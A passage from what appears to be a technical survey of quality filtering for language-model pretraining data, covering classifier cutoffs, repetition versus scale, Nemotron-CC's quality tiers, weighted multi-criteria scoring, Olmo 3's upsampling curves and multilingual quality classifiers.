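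The formula also doesn't account for the supply of data. At a constant 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens needed grows with the square root of compute, while the recommended share of the data grows only with the fourth root. Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, including rewritten text. If the formula held that far, a training run of about 4 × 10^24 operations would need 3.5 trillion tokens, and the recommended share would supply almost exactly that many. Any larger run would have to repeat text or use a looser cutoff than recommended.

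In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada and colleagues dispute the trend. They varied the share of text kept by classifiers based on several trusted sets, and trained models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters without repeating text. The best share differed between settings, but they found no clear trend with compute once they allowed for noise. They think the disagreement is probably because Mizrahi and colleagues relied on extrapolation.

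That is a good objection to the 30% figure, but a weaker one to the shift from 3% towards 10%, most of which occurred within the range that Mizrahi and colleagues tested. Noisy benchmark scores could also easily have hidden a shift in the second study, because the formula gives 2% for the smallest model's full run and only 7% at the maximum compute implied by the study's training settings, about 9 × 10^20 operations. The two teams also used different scores to rank documents, so both results could be right for their own filters.

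Reflection's tests for Beam, which included repeated data, also support a shift towards looser filtering at larger scales. The developers divided English web text into 20 quality tiers, each with 5% of the tokens, and compared cutoffs at a fixed training length. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the best cutoff moved from the top three tiers (15% of the text) at the smallest scale to the top six (30%) at the largest. The full training run was much longer than any of these tests, so Reflection kept nine tiers (45%), a choice based on its judgement of how far the trend would continue rather than on a measured optimum.

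### Combining quality and repetition in one formula

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, tried to predict the trade-off without a new experiment for every cutoff. The ByteDance researchers scored deduplicated English web text with two classifiers, one from the FineWeb project, and averaged the scores. They then divided the text into the top 5%, the next 15% and four bands of 20% each. They treat training as the accumulation of information:

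information = Σ f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR / log K))

The sum runs over the bands. M is the number of unique tokens used from a band, R is the average number of passes through them, and K is the total number of training tokens. The density f measures how much a token in that band is worth, and λ increases with model size. The expression in brackets grows quickly over the first passes and then flattens, which happens sooner for larger models. The fitted f drops by about 60% from each band to the next.

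Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to 27 runs with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. It predicted the error of models of up to 7 billion parameters, and of mixtures it had not been fitted to, with an average deviation of 0.15%. Ranking mixtures is harder because their errors are close together. For 25 new mixtures at one model size, the correlation between predicted and measured errors was 0.76.

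They then searched for the best mixture from a pool of 500 billion tokens. The top 5% contains 25 billion tokens, and the number of passes in the last column is calculated from that figure.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share from the top 5% | Passes through the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 300 billion | 76% | 9 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 trillion | 50% | 20 |
| 7 billion | 300 billion | 55% | 7 |
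| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 40% | 16 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, nearly all the text in the shorter run comes from the top 20% of the pool. In the longer run, about a fifth comes from the next 20%, so the effective cutoff loosens from roughly the top 20% to the top 40%.

The high numbers of passes should be treated with caution. Liu and colleagues did not let a lower band supply a larger share than a higher one. In the 7-billion-parameter model's longest run, the top two bands supply almost equal shares, although the second contains three times as much text. Without that restriction, the formula might have recommended fewer passes through the top 5%. The formula also assumes that extra passes never do harm, which conflicts with the experiments in which prediction error rose.

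### When text is scarcer than compute

When good text is very scarce, a training run long enough for only a few passes through a large corpus can repeat the best part dozens of times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports tests with 100-million-parameter models, trained for 10 billion tokens on a mixture of high-scoring text and ordinary web text. A cutoff that kept the top 20% left 5 billion tokens in the high-scoring pool, and one that kept the top 1% left 132 million. If half the training tokens came from this pool, the model would go through it once at the 20% cutoff and 38 times at the 1% cutoff.

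In these tests, loosening the filter consistently worked better than repeating the best text, though the benefit shrank as the pools grew. The German results are consistent with this, because the strict selection there had 28 billion tokens and the model made at most about seven passes through it.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested an extreme case. They applied several existing filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from unfiltered Common Crawl. RefinedWeb's rules kept 13% of the sample, about 87 million tokens, and DCLM's full pipeline kept 2.1%, about 14 million. The researchers then trained models of different sizes for many passes and compared the lowest prediction errors the models could reach.

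The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but eventually gave the best for models of 330 million parameters or more. The researchers suggest that a large enough model can learn from bad text without losing what it learns from good text. In one test, even adding documents with shuffled words improved a 330-million-parameter model after long training. Such documents still contain information because words like "France" and "Paris" occur together in them.

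The advantage of unfiltered text takes longer to appear in a larger pool. A one-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample to beat one trained on text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules, three passes through a sample of 2 billion tokens, and ten through one of 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered text never caught up on the largest sample.

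Mohri and colleagues extend this trend to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens and estimate that unfiltered text would become the better choice at around 10^30 operations, 2,000 times the 5 × 10^26 they give for the largest known training runs. A model trained with 10^30 operations on four passes through the crawl would have about 170 trillion parameters. The estimate is therefore no reason to abandon filtering now, and the researchers expect filters to remain important when compute is limited. They measured prediction error and did not test FineWeb-Edu's classifier, so the crossover for exam scores at its cutoff of 3 could occur at a different amount of compute.

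### Setting a cutoff for a fixed token budget

A developer who knows the length of the training run can start by removing near-duplicates across the corpus and counting the unique tokens left at several cutoffs. Dividing the web-text token budget by each count gives the number of passes the run would make over the data kept at that cutoff. Up to about four passes, repetition alone is a weak reason to loosen a cutoff that did well in trial runs. Between four and ten passes, a strict cutoff may still be better than a much looser one, especially for a small model, but the developer should test intermediate cutoffs and adjust the weight decay. Beyond ten passes, little evidence supports repeating a whole filtered dataset instead of adding more text.

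For FineWeb-Edu, a budget of 500 billion web tokens requires 2.5 passes over the text kept at a cutoff of 3, which is reasonable. A budget of 2 trillion requires ten passes at that cutoff and fewer than two at a cutoff of 2, so a cutoff between 2 and 3 would be worth testing. If the amount of unique text shrinks at a constant percentage rate between those cutoffs, setting the cutoff at a raw classifier output of 2.0 would leave about 0.47 trillion tokens, or just over four passes. At 5 trillion, a cutoff of 3 would require 25 passes, so a cutoff of 2 is the more plausible starting point.

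The trial runs have to repeat their text as many times as the planned run will, so their supply of text must shrink in proportion. Testing at two or three model sizes would also show whether the best cutoff loosens with scale, as it did for Reflection.

Developers can repeat better text more often instead of repeating all the selected text equally. *Olmo 3* (2025) tested this with one-billion-parameter models and found that it beat a flat cutoff at every level of repetition tried.

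## Tiers, combined classifiers and several criteria in place of one cutoff

FineWeb-Edu's single cutoff discards a page with a raw score of 2.49 but keeps one with a 2.51, which then counts as much as a page with a 4. Developers can instead sort the corpus into quality tiers, combine several classifiers, judge pages on several criteria, or repeat higher-scoring pages more often. All of these methods still discard text, but they give developers more control over what to discard and how to use the rest in training.

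### How Nvidia built its tiers

Nvidia's Nemotron-CC is a well-documented example. Su and colleagues took 99 Common Crawl snapshots and three classifiers: DCLM's, and two of FineWeb-Edu's design, one trained on Mixtral's grades and one on Nemotron's. They then followed these steps:

1. Score every document with each classifier.
2. Rank the documents by each classifier's score, and cut each ranking into 20 buckets, numbered 0 to 19, with about 5% of the documents in each.
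3. Give each document the highest of its three bucket numbers.
4. Test each of the 20 resulting buckets by training a model on its text.
5. Group the buckets into five tiers according to the results.

The ranking in step 2 puts the classifiers' scores on a common scale. The raw scores can't be compared directly because DCLM's classifier outputs a probability and the other two assign points.

The two educational classifiers might put a forum answer about why a bicycle chain slips in buckets 12 and 14, because it has little to do with a school curriculum. DCLM's classifier was trained on popular Reddit explanations and might put it in bucket 19. Its final bucket would then be 19, the highest of the three.

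Taking the highest number makes the buckets unequal. The top bucket would hold 5% of the documents if the three rankings were identical, and 14% (1 − 0.95³) if they were independent. It holds 12.6% of the tokens, which suggests that the classifiers don't agree much about the best pages. The comparison is rough because a bucket with long documents has a larger share of the tokens than of the documents.

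For step 4, the researchers took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 900 billion tokens and continued its training for another 50 billion, once for each bucket. The bucket supplied 34% of the new tokens, or 17 billion, and the original mixture supplied the rest so that the training text did not change too abruptly. Twenty such tests use a trillion tokens, the same as one of Nvidia's ordinary comparison runs, which takes about 41,000 H100-hours. This method tests 20 kinds of text on a fairly large model with little compute, but it measures what a bucket adds late in training, which may differ from its value at the start.

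Bucket 19 did far better than any other, while buckets 12 to 18 hardly differed from one another. Su and colleagues used the results as a guide for these tiers:

| Tier | Buckets | Tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 553 billion | 12.6% |
| Medium-high | 18 | 504 billion | 11.5% |
| Medium | 12 to 17 | 2,023 billion | 46.2% |
| Medium-low | 7 to 11 | 894 billion | 20.4% |
| Low | 0 to 6 | 402 billion | 9.2% |

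A developer with these results has little reason to set a cutoff between buckets 12 and 18. Lowering the cutoff from 18 to 12 adds 2 trillion tokens that are about as good as those in bucket 18. Keeping only bucket 19 raises quality sharply but leaves just 553 billion tokens. The results do not explain why bucket 18 has a tier of its own.

### Using the tiers in training

Nvidia's 15-trillion-token training run had two phases. The top three tiers of Nemotron-CC supplied 59% of the text in the first phase, which covered 9 trillion tokens. The high tier alone supplied 31% of the text in the second, which covered 6 trillion. Both phases included original and rewritten pages.

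The run still had a cutoff, at bucket 12, because it used no text from the two lowest tiers, which hold nearly 30% of the original tokens. The tiers mainly allowed Nvidia to train on a broad supply of text first and then on the best of it in a later stage. IMU-1's rising cutoffs serve the same purpose.

Sorting pages by quality also lets a developer process good and bad pages differently. Su and colleagues found that the usual hand-written rules removed 18% of the tokens in pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated 3 or higher. They then trained three 8-billion-parameter models for a trillion tokens each. The MMLU score was 54.1 with the rules applied to all pages, 55.5 with no rules, and 57.5 with the rules applied only to pages that scored below 3. Averages on other benchmarks stayed between 60.3 and 60.9. MMLU scores can easily vary by a point or two between runs, so the clearer benefit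 of exempting high-scoring pages is that it leaves 22% more high-scoring text than applying the rules to every page.

The rewriting also depended on the tier. A 12-billion-parameter model rewrote low-tier pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors and clutter. This raised the benchmark average from 52.5 to 54.0 but lowered MMLU from 48.2 to 47.1. The same model turned high-tier pages into questions with answers, condensed passages and lists of facts, so that the training data would present the same content in new forms. Replacing four of eight passes through the high-tier pages with these versions raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7. Su and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten text was faithful to the originals.

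### Classifiers that rarely agree

Combining classifiers is useful because they select very different pages. In one 2021 snapshot, FineWeb-Edu's classifier marked 5.2 million documents as high quality and DCLM's marked 7.3 million. Only 1.15 million documents were in both sets, which is 10.1% of the documents selected by at least one classifier. Using either classifier alone would have dropped most of the other's selections (78% of FineWeb-Edu's and 84% of DCLM's).

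The two classifiers still agree more often than they would by chance. DCLM's classifier marks about 11% of tokens as high quality. If it marks a similar share of documents, it would also mark about 11% of FineWeb-Edu's choices by chance, but it actually marks 22%.

Models trained on either selection do well, so the pages that only one classifier chooses are probably useful too. Across 13 snapshots, single classifiers marked 8% to 14% of the tokens as high quality, and Nvidia's combination marked 25%. Su and colleagues tested each selection with an 8-billion-parameter model, as in their comparison of graders. They reported the average of nine benchmarks, leaving out MMLU. The table adds an average that also leaves out Social IQA.

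| Classifier | Tokens marked high quality | Reported average | Without Social IQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 8% | 59.0 | 60.6 | 55.4 |
| DCLM | 11% | 58.4 | 61.5 | 56.0 |
| Trained on Mixtral's grades | 9% | 58.1 | 59.6 | 53.2 |
| Trained on Nemotron's grades | 14% | 58.0 | 61.0 | 54.9 |
| Combination of the last three | 25% | 59.4 | 61.1 | 56.4 |

The combination's one-point lead over DCLM comes entirely from Social IQA. On that test the DCLM model scored 33.9 and the Nemotron one 34.3, while the other three scored about 46. Social IQA questions have three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33. A fault in the two runs or in the testing is a more likely cause of the low scores than DCLM's kind of text, because a model of the same size trained on the published DCLM dataset scored 45.6. Without Social IQA, DCLM leads by 61.5 to 61.1, or by 60.9 to 60.5 if MMLU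 is added to the average.

The combination selects more than twice as much text as DCLM's classifier does. The text is of about the same quality, and there is no good evidence that it is better. For a developer planning a long run, the extra text matters more than a fraction of a point on benchmarks.

Taking the highest bucket means a page is overrated if any one classifier overrates it. In *Gaperon*'s test, DCLM's classifier ranked every leaked MMLU question in its top 5%. Nemotron-CC puts any page in DCLM's top 5% in bucket 19, regardless of the other two classifiers' scores. Su and colleagues did not remove test questions from the dataset, so the high tier probably contains many leaked ones.

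Averaging the scores would be more cautious. Liu and colleagues averaged two classifiers' scores for their formula on repetition, and doing the same here would put the bicycle answer somewhere in the middle. Su and colleagues had only enough time and computing to try one way of combining classifiers, so their results do not show which is better.

### Requiring every criterion

Nvidia's three classifiers are all meant to find generally good text. A developer may instead score pages on separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and keep only those that pass the cutoff for each one.

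Garrod and colleagues combined three of their pairwise scores, for factual accuracy, engagement and pedagogical structure. They split each document into 512-token chunks, averaged the chunk scores, and kept the documents above the median on all three. In FineWeb-Edu-Fortified, a version of FineWeb-Edu with more duplicates removed, 52 million of the 322 million documents passed (16.1%). If the scores were unrelated, 12.5% would pass, and if they ranked documents identically, 50% would. The three scores are evidently only weakly related, so each added cutoff removes almost half of the remaining documents.

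The German filters overlap much more. Of the 30.2 million documents that passed Aynetdinov and colleagues' educational filter, 24.5 million (81%) also passed the filters for coherence and information value, so requiring all three removes about a fifth of the educational filter's selection. This raised the benchmark average by only 0.6 points over the educational filter alone. More than half of that gain comes from OpenBookQA, where the difference is 11 questions out of 495, so the two extra filters may have contributed nothing.

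Garrod and colleagues tested their selection with one-billion-parameter models trained on 45 billion tokens. Mathematics and code made up 30% of the text in every run, and only the other 70% varied.

| Source of the other 70% | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.1 |
| Above the median on all three scores | 39.0 |
| Stricter on structure, looser on the other two | 39.6 |
| Half of the stricter selection, half DCLM | 39.6 |

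The third row comes from a run in which the researchers mistakenly sampled with the wrong cutoffs, at the 70th percentile for structure, the 42nd for accuracy and the 34th for engagement. They reported it as a separate condition, and it did better than the rule they had planned. This is a reason not to read much into the choice of the median, although a difference of 0.6 points between two single runs could be chance.

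The gains over FineWeb-Edu were largest on ARC and HellaSwag, at three to five points, while MMLU hardly changed. Stricter educational filters don't usually raise HellaSwag scores. Selecting for engagement may bring back some of the livelier writing that scores poorly under FineWeb-Edu's rubric, but Garrod and colleagues did not test the criteria one at a time. Their filtered text also came from FineWeb-Edu-Fortified, which has fewer duplicates than the ordinary FineWeb-Edu they used for the baseline. A random sample of FineWeb-Edu-Fortified would have been a fairer comparison.

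### Adding the scores up

Requiring every criterion becomes impractical as the list grows. With ten unrelated criteria and a cutoff at the median of each, one page in 1,024 would pass. A weighted sum avoids this by letting a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another:

Q(x) = w₁Q₁(x) + w₂Q₂(x) + … + w_m Q_m(x)

Here Q₁(x) to Q_m(x) are the scores of page x on m criteria, and the weights set how much each criterion counts. The developer ranks pages by Q and takes as many as needed from the top.

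In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) used small training runs to find the weights. They drew a random set of weights, selected the text with the highest weighted sums, trained an 18-million-parameter model on it, and measured the model's prediction error on held-out text. They found that 256 repetitions were enough. They then fitted a regression model to predict the error from the weights, used it to evaluate far more sets of weights than they could have tested by training, and averaged the best ones. Training the small models took less than 1% of the computing needed for the final 1.3-billion-parameter model.

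The researchers combined 25 scores. Eleven came from classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu's score and QuRating's four. Another four of the eleven were new and covered professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness, which Llama 3.3 had graded with additive rubrics. The other 14 scores were simple measures, such as word counts and similarity to books or Wikipedia. The researchers trained each 1.3-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens selected from SlimPajama, a mixed public corpus.

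| Selection | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Random | 43.78 |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 45.76 |
| QuRating's educational value | 46.16 |
| Readability, the best of the four new scores | 45.89 |
| Four new scores, all required | 45.17 |
| Four new scores, equal weights | 44.13 |
| Four new scores, fitted weights | 46.35 |
| All 25 scores, equal weights | 44.65 |
| All 25 scores, fitted weights | 47.01 |

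Adding criteria did not always improve results. Requiring all four new scores, or weighting them equally, gave worse results than selecting by readability alone, and the plain average of all 25 scores did worse than FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Zhuang and colleagues point out that the scores have very different distributions, which makes equal weights a poor choice. Several of the simple measures are also nearly the same, so a plain average counts nearly the same thing several times.

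Combining 25 scores with fitted weights beat the best single score by 0.85 points. The gain was in science questions and reading comprehension. On commonsense benchmarks, QuRating's educational value score alone did better than the combination, at 46.7 against 45.4.

Educational value received the largest weight, 5.64%, not much more than the 4% each score would have if all were weighted equally. Writing style received only 0.05%, although selecting by writing style alone gave an average of 45.83, slightly higher than selecting with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. A criterion with a tiny weight can therefore still be useful on its own, but it may add little once the other scores are in the sum.

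Scoring accounts for most of the computing the method adds. Running the 11 classifiers over the corpus took 1.4 times as much computing as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model, mostly because of the four new classifiers. Training on twice as many random tokens would have taken less computing overall and reached 45.70. For a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, scoring took only 17% as much computing as training, and a developer can reuse the scores. The fitted weights beat random selection by 1.7 points at that size and by 3.1 points at 7.2 billion parameters. Zhuang and colleagues did not compare the larger models with one trained on text chosen by a single good score, so the advantage of combining scores at those sizes is unknown.

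### Four pages under three rules

The rules can select quite different pages from the same scores. In this invented example, the scores are percentiles, and the weights are 0.5 for accuracy, 0.2 for engagement and 0.3 for structure.

| Page about tides | Accuracy | Engagement | Structure | Above 50 on all three | Weighted sum | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson for ten-year-olds | 80 | 85 | 90 | Yes | 84 | 90 |
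| Physics lecturer's notes | 95 | 30 | 80 | No | 77.5 | 95 |
| Plain fact sheet | 55 | 55 | 55 | Yes | 55 | 55 |
| Lively page that says wind causes tides | 15 | 95 | 85 | No | 52 | 95 |

Suppose the developer has room for two pages. Requiring all three qualities selects the lesson and the mediocre fact sheet, and rejects the lecturer's notes because they are dry. The weighted sum selects the lesson and the notes. Nvidia's rule of taking the highest score selects the notes and the page with the wrong explanation. That rule makes sense when all the scores estimate the same thing, but not when they measure different qualities.

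The ranking depends on the weights. With equal weights, the page about wind gets 65 and overtakes the fact sheet, because its charm and good organisation offset its inaccuracy. A developer who considers accuracy essential could first drop the pages below an accuracy cutoff and rank the rest by a weighted sum. This would work only as well as the accuracy score does.

### Labels that developers can combine themselves

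Scoring a corpus on many criteria takes a lot of compute, which published labels could save other developers. *propella-1* describes three small language models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, that label a document on 18 properties. Besides educational value, these include reasoning, information density, commercial bias, intended audience, how quickly the content goes out of date, and whether it contains personal information. The company ellamind has released labels for more than three billion documents, including 156 million from the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC.

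With such labels, a developer can select pages with substantial reasoning, little marketing and no personal information, then change the rule without rescoring the pages. The developer could keep a legal analysis for its reasoning even if it scores poorly on educational value. The largest model takes about 10 hours to label a million documents on one H100.

A combined quality score can miss some flaws. The researchers labelled 10,000 documents from each of Nemotron-CC's five tiers and found that higher tiers had better writing and more information on average. But even the high tier contained some pages that were mostly marketing, had little content or were incomplete.

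These findings about the pages are useful, but they do not show that removing such pages would improve a model. The researchers had not yet trained any models on text selected with their labels, and they call doing so the most important next step. They also checked the labels against those of another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, instead of against people's. In *Meta-rater*, badly combined criteria did worse than one good score, which is a reason for caution here.

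### Sampling by score

A developer can decide how many times to include a page, not only whether to keep it. The Allen Institute for AI did this for the web text in *Olmo 3*, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Its developers first removed duplicates, which reduced the number of web pages from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. Deduplication also removed the extra weight that duplication gives to better pages, so the developers restored it by repeating the highest-scoring pages.

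They sorted the pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality tiers, using a fastText classifier that learned from trusted examples instead of a model's grades. For each topic they then chose an upsampling curve u(q), which gives the number of times to include a page at quality percentile q. If the topic has P tokens, with q running from 0 to 1, the training text receives

P × ∫ u(q) dq

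A flat cutoff is the special case in which u is 0 below the cutoff and constant above it. The developers instead used curves that rise with quality, up to a maximum of seven copies. Each topic's curve had to yield the number of tokens they had assigned to that topic.

Here is an invented topic with 100 billion tokens that has to supply 150 billion. Both methods drop the bottom 40% of the text.

| Quality percentile | Unique tokens | Copies with a flat cutoff | Copies with a rising curve |
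|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 40 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 40 to 70 | 30 billion | 2.5 | 1 |
| 70 to 90 | 20 billion | 2.5 | 3 |
| 90 to 95 | 5 billion | 2.5 | 5 |
| 95 to 100 | 5 billion | 2.5 | 7 |
| Tokens supplied | | 150 billion | 150 billion |

The two versions use the same unique text, but the top tenth supplies 60 billion tokens with the curve and 25 billion with the flat cutoff.

When there is more text than the run needs, sampling by score can make the selection narrower. Suppose a run needs 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion. A flat cutoff keeps one copy of the top 25%. Sampling by score could instead include the top 5% three times, which uses 150 billion tokens, and fill the remaining 100 billion with one copy of the next 10%. This discards 85% of the pool instead of 75%.

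Rising curves beat flat cutoffs in the developers' trial runs with limited data, and the maximum of seven copies also came from experiments. The classifier was trained on instructions, conversations and simple explanations, so these results may not hold as strongly for educational scores.

*Olmo 3* also reports evidence on graded scores, from code. The developers used Hugging Face's educational scores for program files and sampled from the top 20% in each programming language, giving more weight to higher scores. In short training runs, this led to better results on coding tests than sampling in the natural proportions or taking only the highest-scoring files. Taking only those files may select ones that are too similar, or rely too heavily on the highest scores, where such classifiers are least reliable.

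Ranking pages within each topic also prevents a stricter quality rule from changing the balance of topics. *Organize the Web* traced most of FineWeb-Edu's effect on benchmarks, including its loss on HellaSwag, to its mix of topics and formats. The Olmo developers chose the topic mix separately, by training many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures and predicting which mixture would give the lowest average error on their tests. The chosen mix contained much more science, mathematics and software text than the web does. In trials with one-billion-parameter models, it reduced the error on 41 of 54 tasks and increased it slightly on the other 13.

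The final training mixture contained 4.5 trillion tokens of web text from about a third of the deduplicated pages. If those pages were of average length, the model trained on each about 1.7 times on average. For a later stage of 100 billion tokens, the developers took web pages only from the top 10% by quality. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection adopted the same kind of upsampling for the nine tiers of web text that it kept for Beam.

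## Using the scale for other languages and kinds of text

Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu for English web pages. A developer with Portuguese pages, medical articles or PDFs can follow the same steps but may have to replace every component. The rubric describes what a schoolteacher would find useful, which may not be what the developer wants. The grader has to be able to grade text in the developer's language, and the classifier needs an embedding model that represents that language well. Changing any of these, or the pool of pages, can alter how much text passes a cutoff of 3.

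### An English classifier on Portuguese pages

*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) translated FineWeb-Edu's prompt and had GPT-4o grade 120,000 Portuguese web pages. On 10,000 of these pages that were held out, FineWeb-Edu's own classifier had a precision of 0.45, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.48 at a cutoff of 3.

A filter that rejected every page could get the same figures. If about 9% of the pages had a grade of 3 or more, and the researchers averaged each measure over "keep" and "drop", rejecting everything would give a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 1 for "drop", and zero on both for "keep". The averages would be about 0.45 for precision, 0.50 for recall and 0.48 for F1. The researchers don't explain how they calculated their figures, but they found that only about 10% of their documents scored highly for education or for science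 and technology. The English classifier therefore probably dropped nearly everything. It may still have ranked the pages usefully, which F1 at a fixed cutoff doesn't measure.

Almeida and colleagues then trained a linear regression on the other 110,000 grades, using embeddings from BERTimbau, a Portuguese text encoder. Its F1 was 0.77, close to the 0.82 that Penedo and colleagues reported for English. Both classifiers were tested on the same pages and GPT-4o grades, so the improvement came from the new encoder and the Portuguese training examples.

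The Portuguese score's benefit to a language model is less clear. The high-scoring pages were too few to train on alone, so the researchers added them to 80 billion tokens from another Portuguese corpus, for a total of about 100 billion. They continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter English model for two passes on the mixture and, separately, for two passes on the other corpus alone. The model trained on the mixture was ahead at first, fell behind between 60 and 150 billion tokens, and finished up to 1.5 points ahead on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect score. The mixture also contained more text and included pages chosen for science and technology, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the educational cutoff.

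### Checking graders in 35 languages

Retraining for one language at a time takes a lot of work. Ali and colleagues tried to cover 35 European languages with one pipeline, JQL ("Judging Quality across Languages"). They translated the 511 English pages that people had graded into the other languages with DeepL, or with GPT-4o where DeepL had no coverage. Twelve language models then graded the translations. The prompt and the models' answers stayed in English, because a model can often understand a language that it writes badly.

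The table shows how well some of the models matched the human ranking, as a Spearman correlation averaged over all 35 languages.

| Grader | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.46 |

The best graders were about equally good in every language. Across the 13 languages the researchers examined most closely, Gemma-3-27B's correlation ranged only from 0.68 in German to 0.72 in Polish. The smallest model was much less consistent. Its correlation was 0.60 in German but 0.40 in Finnish, so a developer who tested it only in German would have badly overestimated how well it graded Finnish text.

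These tests measure whether a grader understands the language, but not whether it can judge pages originally written in it. A translated American lesson keeps its American content, so a page about the Finnish school curriculum or Lithuanian history could cause difficulties that never arise in this test. Ali and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and explain that grading pages by hand in every language was not feasible.

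### One small classifier for many languages

The researchers took their training data from FineWeb2, Hugging Face's collection of web text in languages other than English. They sampled up to 500,000 unfiltered pages per language and had the three best graders from different model families score them, which produced grades for more than 14 million documents.

The classifier uses Snowflake Arctic Embed 2.0, a multilingual embedding model that gives similar embeddings to texts with the same meaning in different languages. Ali and colleagues froze the embedding model and trained a small neural network on top of it for each grader. Half a million pages were enough for training, or about 14,000 for each of the 35 languages. For the versions they used to filter text, they included many more pages with grades of 4 and 5 than a random sample would contain. This addresses the trouble FineWeb-Edu's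 classifier has with rare high grades.

The small classifiers' scores correlated slightly better with human scores (0.72 to 0.75) than did those of the graders they were trained on (0.68 to 0.70). Part of the improvement comes from the decimal scores. All the networks share one embedding, so adding another takes little extra compute. With six networks attached, a single A100 GPU scored about 11,000 documents a minute.

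A classifier can also work in a language for which it had no grades in training. The correlation averaged 0.74 when the researchers trained and tested in the same language, 0.73 when they trained on other languages of the same family, and 0.70 when they trained only on other families. Results were weak for Irish, Maltese and Basque, probably because the embedding model was trained on little text in those languages. Without retraining, the final classifiers did about as well on Arabic, Thai and Chinese translations as on the European ones. The quality of the embedding model therefore seems to matter more than having grades in the target language.

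### Why JQL uses ranks

The three classifiers ranked pages similarly, with correlations above 0.87, but the one trained on Gemma's grades gave the highest scores on average and the one trained on Llama's gave the lowest. Ali and colleagues therefore set the cutoff by rank. At their 0.7 setting, a page must score higher than 70% of pages on each classifier, so at most 30% of pages can pass.

They compared the results with FineWeb2's hand-written filters. For each of 13 languages, they trained 2-billion-parameter models on up to 27 billion tokens and tested them on translated versions of MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC.

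| Cutoff | Tokens kept, compared with FineWeb2's rules | Final benchmark result, compared with FineWeb2's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Above 60% of pages | +4.8% | +4.6% |
| Above 70% of pages | −15.8% | +7.2% |

The benchmark changes are relative changes in the probability that a model gives the right answer, not in the share of questions it gets right. If that probability were 8%, an improvement of 7.2% would raise it to about 8.6%. The gain is small in absolute terms, but the looser cutoff achieves it while keeping more text, which may be the most useful result for a language with little web text. The 0.7 setting also beat FineWeb2's rules in Arabic, Thai and Chinese.

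Both cutoffs are much looser than FineWeb-Edu's. The stricter of the two did better, so the best cutoff for quality alone may be higher still, at least for languages with enough text.

### Borrowing a classifier from another language

Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, tested borrowing with longer training runs. Their classifiers learned to tell trusted text from random web pages, without model-written grades. The trusted text included exam questions, instructions with answers, and Wikipedia material. They filtered FineWeb2 with each classifier, usually keeping the top 10%, and trained a one-billion-parameter model on 103 billion tokens of the result.

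| Classifier trained on | French | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 39.5 | 36.4 | 40.2 |
| The same language | 40.9 | 37.5 | 41.9 |
| Many languages together | 40.6 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Many languages, keeping 15% | 42.1 | 39.0 | not tested |
| Nordic languages only | 41.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Romance languages except French | 40.6 | not tested | not tested |

A classifier trained on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic selected better French text than one trained on French, but this doesn't show that the Nordic languages are a better source than French itself. The lead was only 0.6 points, and the French average moved by 0.8 points when Turki and colleagues changed only the random seed used to sample the classifier's training data. The results do suggest that filtering with a classifier trained on other languages is better than not filtering, since both such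 classifiers beat unfiltered text by more than 0.8 points.

The researchers also found that the Nordic classifier ranked French pages much as the French one did, with a correlation of 0.88. The correlation was only 0.71 for the classifier trained on Romance languages other than French. They suspect that it learned grammatical patterns from Spanish and Italian that don't quite fit French. But this classifier differed from the other two in its trusted text as well as its languages. It used a larger and different collection, which could be a simpler explanation for the lower correlation.

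What carries over between languages could be something like clear and informative writing, or the layout of Wikipedia articles and question-and-answer templates, which look alike everywhere. Turki and colleagues say their experiments can't separate the two.

A borrowed classifier almost certainly needs a new cutoff. The Nordic classifier gives scores from 0 to 1, but 90% of French pages scored below 0.027. Keeping only pages above the usual cutoff of 0.5 would have discarded nearly all the French text, including most of the pages that turned out to be useful. The English classifier may have failed on Portuguese partly for the same reason.

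The best share to keep also varied. In French, keeping 15% instead of 10% raised the average by 1.5 points, more than the choice of classifier did. In Arabic, which has less text, the researchers normally kept 56%. Keeping only the top 10% meant repeating that text ten times, and lowered the average from 37.6 to 37.0 with the multilingual classifier. This loss was small, about twice the 0.3-point shift that a new seed caused in Arabic. Aynetdinov and colleagues' strict German selection did better, but the model made fewer passes over it.

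### ELMOD: German cutoffs from 0 to 3

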